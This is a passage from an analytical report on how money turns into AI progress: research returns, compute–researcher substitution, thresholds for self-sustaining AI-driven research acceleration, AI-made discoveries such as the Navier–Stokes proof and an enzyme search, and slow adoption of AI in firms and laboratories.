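Labs therefore gained more from the Transformer each time they bought more compute, without needing another idea. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large Transformers of one modern type. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of standard Transformers. So a study that uses an old model as its baseline can show rapid algorithmic progress in years when researchers found nothing new.

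The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the comparison with LSTMs extends the trend by about five powers of ten, so a small error in the slope would change the factor of 352 considerably. The experiments also leave out data quality and everything since 2023. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds model size and data fixed and estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year.

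Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains favoured large training runs but explain this differently. Labs expected their compute to grow, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to seek methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do. On this account, scale dependence reflects what labs chose to work on, and algorithms could keep improving without larger runs.

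Both explanations have much the same practical result for a funder today. Research funding is more useful alongside compute funding, because a lab with a large training budget gets more from the same idea than a lab with a small budget. The better-funded lab may also be the only one able to tell whether the idea works. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

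### Estimates of the return

Estimating the return to research also requires a growth rate for research effort. Staff at frontier labs have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. Other estimates of algorithmic progress give very different returns.

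| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Return if effort triples | Eventual gain from doubling effort once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed model size and data | 1.6× | 0.4 | 1.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training at the compute frontier | 2.1× | 0.7 | 1.6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training | 3× | 1.0 | 2× |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2.1 | 4.3× |
| MIRI | Catch-up, all training | 16–60× | 2.5–3.7 | 5.7–13× |

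The lowest rows should carry little weight for frontier research because they partly measure imitation and better data. The top rows are too narrow because they leave out reinforcement learning. A return of about 1 is a reasonable working assumption, though half or twice that would also fit the evidence.

The threefold gain covers 2012 to 2023, but the staff counts begin in 2022 and include people who do no research. If effort grew more slowly before 2022, the true return was higher than 1.

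Tadepalli compares estimates based on other data. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods, found a return of 0.83 for computer chess. Later studies found about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in lab staff. Tadepalli measures efficiency growth mainly by how fast the compute needed to run a model at a fixed test score has fallen.

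Nearly all of these studies attribute the whole efficiency gain to research effort. If part of it came from larger training runs, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, their estimates of the returns to research are too high, and hiring researchers without expanding training would achieve less than the table implies.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

So far R has been a single number, but a lab has to divide its budget between people and experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a lab short of chips can compensate by hiring more researchers, who might design better experiments or run smaller ones. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits how much the other can contribute.

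Suppose a lab gives equal weight to both inputs and hires ten times as many researchers without buying more chips. Its research effort rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.6, 3.2-fold if σ is 1 (as Greenblatt's formula assumes), and not at all if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If labs respond by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are substitutes. This approach gave a σ of 2.58.

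But frontier models also grew, and a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, counting experiments of near-frontier size instead of raw compute. Each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from 0. That would make researchers and experiments almost perfect complements.

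The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run never changed, so they warn that the estimate near 0 could be badly wrong. The assumption also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used far more compute on experiments than on final training runs in 2024.

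Labs' ability to predict large-scale results from small tests matters most in the end. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that scaling laws already allow some prediction of this kind, and that more research could improve it. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheap way to learn more, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

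### AI systems that do AI research

Labs can now also turn money into research effort by paying for computing time and having AI models do part of the work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

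This creates a loop. Better models do more research, the research raises algorithmic efficiency, and higher efficiency produces better models. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × extra effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

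They set the return at 1. For the last quantity they use the ECI slope of 6.5, assuming that better algorithms raise capability exactly as extra training compute does. The condition is therefore met if one more ECI point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

At the threshold, a model that is one point better raises research effort by 15%. With a return of 1, efficiency eventually rises by 15% too, which makes the next model about one point better. Each one-point improvement therefore leads to another, without any additional people or chips.

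Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close labs are by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher on the ECI. They assumed that AI gave researchers no measurable help at the start of this period. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

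At 9%, an initial gain of one point leads to a further gain of just over half a point, which leads to about 0.3 more, and so on. The sum comes to about 2.3 points. So the loop would not sustain itself, but it would still more than double the eventual effect of any money that improved the models in the first place. (This leaves out the separate loop through revenue.)

### How far to trust 15% and 9%

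The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. It relies on staff's own estimates of their productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think were very likely overestimates. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point. Also, the staff who reported the fourfold gain were using Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

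A more basic problem is that researchers' productivity is only one part of research effort. Labour has an exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula, so making researchers four times as productive raises effort only 2.1-fold if experimental compute stays the same. That increase in effort is about 5% per ECI point. An initial gain of one point would then lead to a total gain of only about 1.4 points.

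On the other hand, a recent rise may not show in an average. Suppose, for illustration, that AI had made researchers twice as productive by the twelfth of the 16 points and four times as productive by the last. Each of the last four points would then have added 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is increasing. Epoch AI found some outside evidence of this in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors completed a very large amount of work rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026.

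The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. With the return of 1.89 that one study found for language models, the threshold would be about 8%, and labs might already have passed it. With a return of 0.7, it would be about 22%. If the ECI slope is 4, as the comparison of Llama models suggested, a return of 1 gives a threshold of 25%. Labs are therefore plausibly still below the threshold, but the gap between 9% and 15% is not a measured safety margin.

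Tadepalli's result is closer to an even split. For acceleration to sustain itself in that model, AI must take over a growing share of research tasks and do more work per unit of compute, both fast enough. Tadepalli drew values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. That share depends partly on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability that acceleration will sustain itself. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fastest fifth.

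Chan and colleagues conclude that labs have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They calculate that if AI did all the research, and the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. This assumes that nothing else runs short. Experimental compute is the input most likely to, and Tadepalli's model leaves it out. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate near 0 is correct, a vast number of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

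Paying for more AI work may also bring quickly diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People working on the same problem cost roughly $2,500 per 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may get further before they stall.

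## From capable models to scientific and mathematical discoveries

With a capable enough model, a lab can pay for a discovery by the attempt. People choose a problem, hundreds or thousands of AI agents work on it at once, and a test discards the attempts that fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

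If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 100 independent attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, 1,000 give 63%, and 3,000 give 95%. Money pays for more attempts, so it can make even an unreliable method dependable, as long as each attempt has some chance of success. These figures somewhat overstate the odds in real searches, because agents running on the same model tend to fail in the same ways.

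Someone or something also has to check every attempt, so

expected cost of a success = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / p

Suppose an attempt costs $100 and p is again one in a thousand. If a check costs $1, a success costs $101,000 on average, and halving the price of computing cuts that almost in half. If a check costs $1,000, a success costs $1.1 million, and halving the price of computing saves less than 5%.

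Three results from September and October 2026 came from searches of very different sizes.

| | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | 3SUM and shortest paths (Anthropic) | Enzyme search (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | about 10,000 | one session | about 950 |
| Time | 88 hours, plus 17 for checking | not disclosed | 21 hours |
| Output tokens | about 130 billion | 16 million | not disclosed |
| Cost of computing | several million dollars | not disclosed | not disclosed |
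| Test of the result | computer-checked proof | computer-checked proof | laboratory experiments, unfinished |

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, worth $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a "blowup" can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

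On September 1, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI's researchers assigned a new internal model all the open ones and some easier problems. The problems' official wording allows for a proof or a disproof, and the researchers gave the different versions to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours.

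The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents from the other problems to it, gave them the Euler solution, and later shared each group's most useful insights with the others. Partway through, they also switched to a further-trained version of the model. People made only a few decisions, but those decisions determined which problems got the computing power.

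The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours, while the Navier–Stokes result took up to 880,000, about 176 times as many, even though the agents could start from the Euler solution. The agent time needed for a discovery can evidently rise steeply with its difficulty.

A second model, GPT-6 Astra, translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people must still confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

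OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which fits OpenAI's estimate. The other 170 billion went to the Euler result and the remaining problems. Counting only the successful Navier–Stokes search would therefore understate the cost of the whole effort by more than half.

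These sums exclude the cost of training the model, but they are tiny compared with the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. One per cent of that budget would pay for about 100 searches at $5 million each, so a frontier lab is more likely to run out of famous, precisely stated problems than of money to attempt them. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who called the process "very expensive" but added that such costs tend to fall.

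### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes how a much smaller search overturned two central assumptions of theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. After failing for decades to lower either exponent, researchers adopted the hypothesis that nobody could, and used it to argue that many other problems were hard too. The new algorithm lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

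This result came from a session in which an Anthropic employee told an internal version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic methods whose security rested on the difficulty of a related problem. Without being asked, Claude found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical inputs and then for the hardest ones, with no human input during the session. It produced 16 million output tokens, not much more than the average Navier–Stokes agent did. Those tokens would cost about $800 at GPT-6 Astra's public price, but that is another company's price, and the figure excludes any sessions that found nothing.

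Claude could go so far in one session partly because people had already done most of the work. Computer scientists had spent decades building reductions, which convert one problem into another so that a fast method for the second also solves the first. Some reductions linked 3SUM and shortest paths to a problem about finding triangles in networks, and researchers had taken these links as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. When Claude found a faster algorithm for one form of the triangle problem, the same reductions produced faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems.

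Claude's algorithm adapts a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an algebraic identity found by Arnold Schönhage. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Anthropic gave them the algorithm in September 2026, and they simplified, strengthened and extended it. Anthropic then used a model to check the main results in Lean.

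The improvement for 3SUM matters in theory but has little practical effect. With a million numbers, the lower exponent saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra overhead. According to Quanta Magazine, the Navier–Stokes proof has no immediate practical use either, because the equations treat fluids as continuous while real fluids consist of molecules. Both results are breakthroughs in the sense of discoveries rather than new applications.

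### Anthropic's enzyme search

Anthropic's biology lab tried a similar method on a question that no proof checker can settle. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the lab's scientists gave Claude agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked them to search DNA databases for more. The agents wrote their own search software.

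NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that they examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that they picked out 3,500 and narrowed those to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, and reported it to the scientists. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

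Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. The agents finished within a day because the data already existed. Other researchers had collected DNA from the ocean, soil and other habitats, and the agents also retrieved raw data from a 2022 experiment showing that infected microbes made large amounts of the RNA in question. Expert guidance helped too. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists.

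As of October 2026, nobody had shown what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London said that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge". By that standard, some 20,000 agent-hours produced a promising candidate, and the slower part of the discovery remains.

### Unpublished ideas and disputes over credit

The Navier–Stokes proof used an approach pioneered by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most people in the field relied on computer simulations, they combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. By 2023 they had proved a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough outside force, whereas the prize problem requires a smooth one.

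Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up this approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement, with help from language models. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until August 15, when they proved a blowup for the Euler equations under a smooth outside force. Rumours about this work prompted OpenAI's effort.

Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI pursued a direction it had learned about from the two of them, and whether private material they had entered into Codex played a part. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was released, that the proofs differ significantly, and that its own Euler result involves no outside force. It recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem. It also says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products helped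 improve its models.

Even by OpenAI's account, other people's unpublished work influenced what it spent money on. A rumour that someone has solved a problem makes an attempt look more promising, and OpenAI committed millions of dollars within days of hearing such a rumour. There is less doubt that published ideas contributed. Quanta Magazine reports that both groups relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

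The enzyme search led to a similar dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, first came across these enzymes in 2022. In 2023, a company he had advised filed a patent covering them. Mestre used Claude for much of his later research and shared with it drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished paper. He calls Anthropic's result essentially the same finding. He does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic suggested.

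Anthropic says it knows of no earlier publication describing the system. It also says that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biologists have no access to them. It acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, but claims credit for spotting the pattern beside it. Mestre says his team had found that pattern more than a year earlier.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the search was independent, because Anthropic has not published its exact prompts. If it was, Mestre's earlier work is good evidence that the method can find real things, but the money paid largely for a rediscovery. Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes says many people in the field already knew about these systems. If expert hints or Mestre's own material guided the agents, 21 hours greatly understates the work the discovery required.

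The disputes may also deprive labs of some of the ideas they depend on. Mestre is ending his projects with Claude, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to enter unpublished results into such tools.

### What AlphaFold needed besides compute

AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and it needed remarkably little computing. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the version that made its name, on 128 cores of Google's own chips for about 11 days. Judged by peak speed, that equals about eight H100s, or roughly 90 chip-days. In one protein-design exercise that Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes, Claude could use up to 12,500 H100-hours, nearly six times as much. (DeepMind's earlier experiments would add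 to AlphaFold's total.)

AlphaFold 2's training data cost far more than its compute. Biologists had been depositing structures in the public Protein Data Bank since 1971, and it held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained the model. Laboratories had worked out each one by experiment, mostly with public money. If a structure costs $100,000 on average, a common rule of thumb, the collection cost about $17 billion.

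Researchers had also agreed on a precise question and an inexpensive way to score the answers. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has asked teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The organisers compare the predictions with the laboratory results, so teams can test their methods without running any experiments.

More computing power in 1995 could not have made up for the missing structures. In a field that still lacks such a collection, extra funding may achieve more in laboratories that gather data than in data centres.

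### Why cheap checking makes spending pay off sooner

Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration could plausibly cover every task whose results are easy to verify, including many parts of mathematics as well as AI algorithms. The gains might eventually spread to tasks that are harder to verify.

Cheap checking separates good attempts from bad ones during a search. It also makes reinforcement learning work better, so models are already stronger on checkable problems when the search begins. In the cost formula, this lowers the cost of each check and raises p.

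Expensive checks also limit how much a faster search can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues show that when the costs of two necessary processes add up, improving only one of them brings less and less. They apply this to the parts of an AI algorithm, but it fits a discovery that needs both a computer search and laboratory work:

total time = search time / speed-up + laboratory time

If the search and the laboratory work each take six weeks, a search that runs ten times faster cuts the total from 12 weeks to 6.6. A search that runs 100 times faster cuts it to about 6.1, and any further speed-up saves less than half a day. In the Navier–Stokes project, formalising and checking the proof took only a fifth as long as the search. Major AI gains have come more slowly in biology than in mathematics because biology depends on laboratory work, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel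 lab work* (2025).

Automated proof checking does not remove all the human work from mathematics either. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it does not make the proof understandable. Buckmaster described one of his and Alpöge's papers as "AI slop" because they had released it before they could write it up properly. Mathematicians can trust a proof checked in Lean at once, but they still need a good deal of time before they can build on its ideas.

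### Protein designs that need a laboratory

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how the company's general-purpose models use reasoning and code to design new proteins, where the final check is a physical experiment. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, some linked to cancer or immune disease, and designed small proteins to attach to these targets. A specialised model then proposed the sequences of building blocks for the designs, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.

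OpenAI's research partner Onava tested the proteins. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the counts.

| Design task | Proteins tested | Proteins that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes for five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| New sequences for three new shapes | 107 | 14 | 13% |
| New sequences for known binders of PD-1 | 59 | 8 | 14% |
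| New sequences for known binders of VEGF-A | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| New sequences for known binders of MDM2 | 88 | 75 | 85% |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

Success was usually much more common when the model altered a protein that already worked. Results also varied widely between targets. Of the 35 successes with new shapes, 18 were for one target and only one was for the hardest.

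The 11% result qualifies the argument about cheap checking. At that rate, a success takes about nine laboratory tests, which is affordable even if each test is expensive. Money can therefore speed up discovery in biology by paying for models with a higher success rate. Doubling the rate to 22% would halve the number of tests per success. Running more agents at the same rate would only add to the candidates waiting to be tested.

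Labs can also screen designs cheaply by computer before they make any, but OpenAI's earlier post *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* warns that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because better scores may not mean more useful proteins. In a preliminary analysis of one such test, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% from RFdiffusion, a specialised model. In the laboratory, however, the original RFdiffusion study reported higher hit rates than GPT-6.2 achieved. OpenAI points out that those rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs and how they define binding. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, told Nature that specialised systems are still necessary for key stages, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

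Binding is also one of the easier properties to test, since the answer is yes or no and a laboratory can test hundreds of proteins in one project. Finding out what an unfamiliar enzyme system does is much harder, because scientists have to design each experiment based on the results of the last. Anthropic is investing in hardware that would let AI agents operate physical devices. But Yuval Elani of Imperial College London said in a CNN story carried by Scripps News that robots are not close to handling the fiddly, one-off experiments that a good student does almost by instinct. For now, speeding up such experiments mostly means paying for more people and laboratory space.

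## From capable models to use in firms, laboratories and clinics

A new model can reach millions of people on the day of its release, but building an application that works in practice usually takes much longer. Before a hospital can rely on AI to read scans, it has to connect the model to its patient records, test it on its own patients, train staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. More funding can speed up some of this work, but it does little to shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year.

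### The argument for slow diffusion

The best-known case for a long delay is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products. They argue that inventions may come quickly, but diffusion is limited by how fast people and institutions change and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

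The adoption of electricity in factories is one precedent. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings around many small motors and reorganised the work. If AI follows the same course, a better model will add little until firms change how they operate.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same delay in AI research. They call research automatable once AI can do it as well as people at the same cost, but note that people could still be doing it after that point because of regulation or slow adoption.

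Stanford HAI estimates that AI infrastructure, models, research and governance together received $143.2 billion in 2025, or 42% of private AI investment, while medicine and healthcare received $11.8 billion. These totals cover investment in AI companies, so they leave out what a bank or hospital spends on changing its own work, which may be the larger cost of adoption.

### How many firms and workers use AI

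Estimates of AI use depend on whom the survey asks. The consultancy McKinsey, whose results Stanford HAI reports, asks people about their organisation. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms. Gallup asked 21,648 US employees about their own use, according to a December 2026 article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The US Census Bureau also asked workers, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*

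| Survey | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2025 | Organisations using AI in at least one function | 88%, up from 78% in 2024 |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Organisations using AI agents at scale in a given function | under 10% for nearly all functions |
| *Firm Data on AI* | Firms actively using AI | 69% |
| Gallup | Employees using AI at work | 53%, with 16% using it daily |
| US Census Bureau | Workers using AI on the job | about 55% |

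McKinsey's 88% includes organisations where only one department uses a chatbot, for example to draft emails. Far fewer organisations were using agents at scale, which means handing over whole stretches of work to them. The technology sector was ahead, with 24% of respondents reporting scaled use of agents in software engineering. Agents have improved a great deal since McKinsey's 2025 survey, so the shares are probably higher now.

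The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people have adopted generative AI at record speed. About 53% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it within three years of ChatGPT's release, a much larger share than used personal computers or the internet at the same stage. Computer use did not reach 69% until 2003, 22 years after IBM launched its PC. Firms are also adopting AI quickly. In Britain, the share using it rose from 61% to 71% during 2025, according to AI News.

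The comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because a PC was an expensive purchase, whereas a chatbot is free to try on a phone people already own. The 53% figure also depends on the survey, since Stanford HAI cites a Microsoft measure that puts US use at only 28%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the number of AI users is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. More than two thirds of the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but for an average of just 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Firms can therefore be slow to depend on AI even when people try it at record speed.

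The two sides disagree about whether AI agents will make reorganisation unnecessary. If an agent could join a firm and learn its systems and habits on the job, as a new employee does, the firm would not have to redesign its work first. Leading models fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's November trial, so for now the case for slow diffusion holds in most jobs.

### Large gains on tasks, small gains for firms

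Experiments on single tasks have found large benefits. Stanford HAI cites studies in which marketing output rose by 50%, and productivity rose by 26% among software developers and by 14 or 15% among customer-support staff. MIT researchers claimed in 2023 that AI could improve a worker's performance by nearly 40%, according to Fortune.

Few firms have seen anything similar. ITPro reports that 89% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on productivity over the previous three years, and 90% saw none on employment. These are executives' impressions, and a firm might miss a small effect or have no good way to measure one.

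The two sets of results are compatible, because a gain on a task helps a firm only in proportion to the time that task takes up:

gain for the firm = share of working time affected × gain on that time

If AI raises output by 25% during 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, total output rises by about 0.9%. An executive could hardly pick that out from everything else that changed in three years. If the same tool helped with half of the week's work, output would rise by 12.5%. (The executives' own hours are only a rough guide to how much their staff use AI.)

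The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a per cent a year. American executives expect 2.25%, AI News reports. ITPro also cites an estimate that AI will add 1.5 percentage points to productivity across the wider economy over a decade. That estimate refers to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Gains of this size would be valuable but easy to miss in a single year's productivity data.

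Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves. The Los Angeles Times article *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 digital workers by the Work AI Institute, which the AI company Glean sponsors. The workers reported saving about 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours checking the output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours do not already account for this, the net saving is less than five hours. Three quarters of the workers felt more productive, but only 13% of organisations saw significant business gains.

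Some of the extra work AI creates falls on colleagues, so users' estimates of time saved leave it out. In one example from the survey report, a junior engineer submitted thousands of lines of AI-written code, and a senior engineer who was already behind schedule had to find the fault. Two in five workers admitted that they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they could not explain. Spending more on AI does not solve this problem by itself. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months without releasing a usable feature, according to the Los Angeles Times.

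Gallup found that, among frequent AI users, 52% spent less time gathering information and 47% spent less time drafting. But 83% spent as much time in meetings as before, and 82% spent as much time with customers. A firm whose output depends mainly on meetings and time with customers will gain little from faster drafting.

### What AI is worth to consumers

Productivity figures miss most of the value people get from free tools. In a 2026 study summarised by Stanford HAI, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used online choice experiments to estimate how much money Americans would accept to give up all generative AI for a month. The average among users was $98 in 2025 and $125 in early 2026. Multiplying $125 by 12 months and about 115 million users gives $172 billion a year, up from $112 billion in 2025. This is consumer surplus, the value people receive beyond what they pay, and it far exceeds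 the revenue US companies earn from generative AI.

The median was much lower, at $11.40 a month, so a minority of enthusiastic users accounts for most of the total. But the median had more than tripled from $3.40 a year earlier, which suggests that ordinary users are finding AI more useful too. Productivity at work could stay flat despite much of this benefit, since people also use AI to plan a holiday or understand a letter from their doctor.

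### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists use AI more than most other occupations do. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini with a survey of 637 scientists in the US and Britain. Nearly half of the respondents used AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research.

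The extra research often runs into a bottleneck at a later stage. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of the scientists had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

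Scientists also have to check what AI produces. Of those who save time by using it, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

These are the scientists' own estimates. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, and many of the researchers work for Google. Both facts make the seven-hour estimate more likely to be too high than too low. They don't obviously explain the growing backlogs, since backlogs don't make AI look good.

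A laboratory can make more discoveries even as its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose it can test 10 ideas a month and AI raises the number it generates from 10 to 30. The backlog then grows by 20 a month, and the laboratory makes more discoveries only if it can tell which 10 of the 30 are the most promising. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that if AI did all the reasoning, coding and analysis better and more cheaply than people, the remaining limits on science would include the choice of what to test, physical evidence, validation, trust and institutions that can answer for decisions.

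Funders could pay for automated laboratories, but James Zou of Stanford University told Hall that these handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing automated labs can be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. The list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries was still short in 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

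*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this reasoning to a prediction by Dario Amodei that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Its starting point is Amdahl's law, a general form of the limit that laboratory work sets on a faster search:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI cannot speed up, because each insight depends on the results of the previous one, and k is the speed-up on everything else. If s is 10%, the overall speed-up is 5.3 times when k is 10 and 9.2 times when k is 100, and however large k gets, it cannot exceed 10 times.

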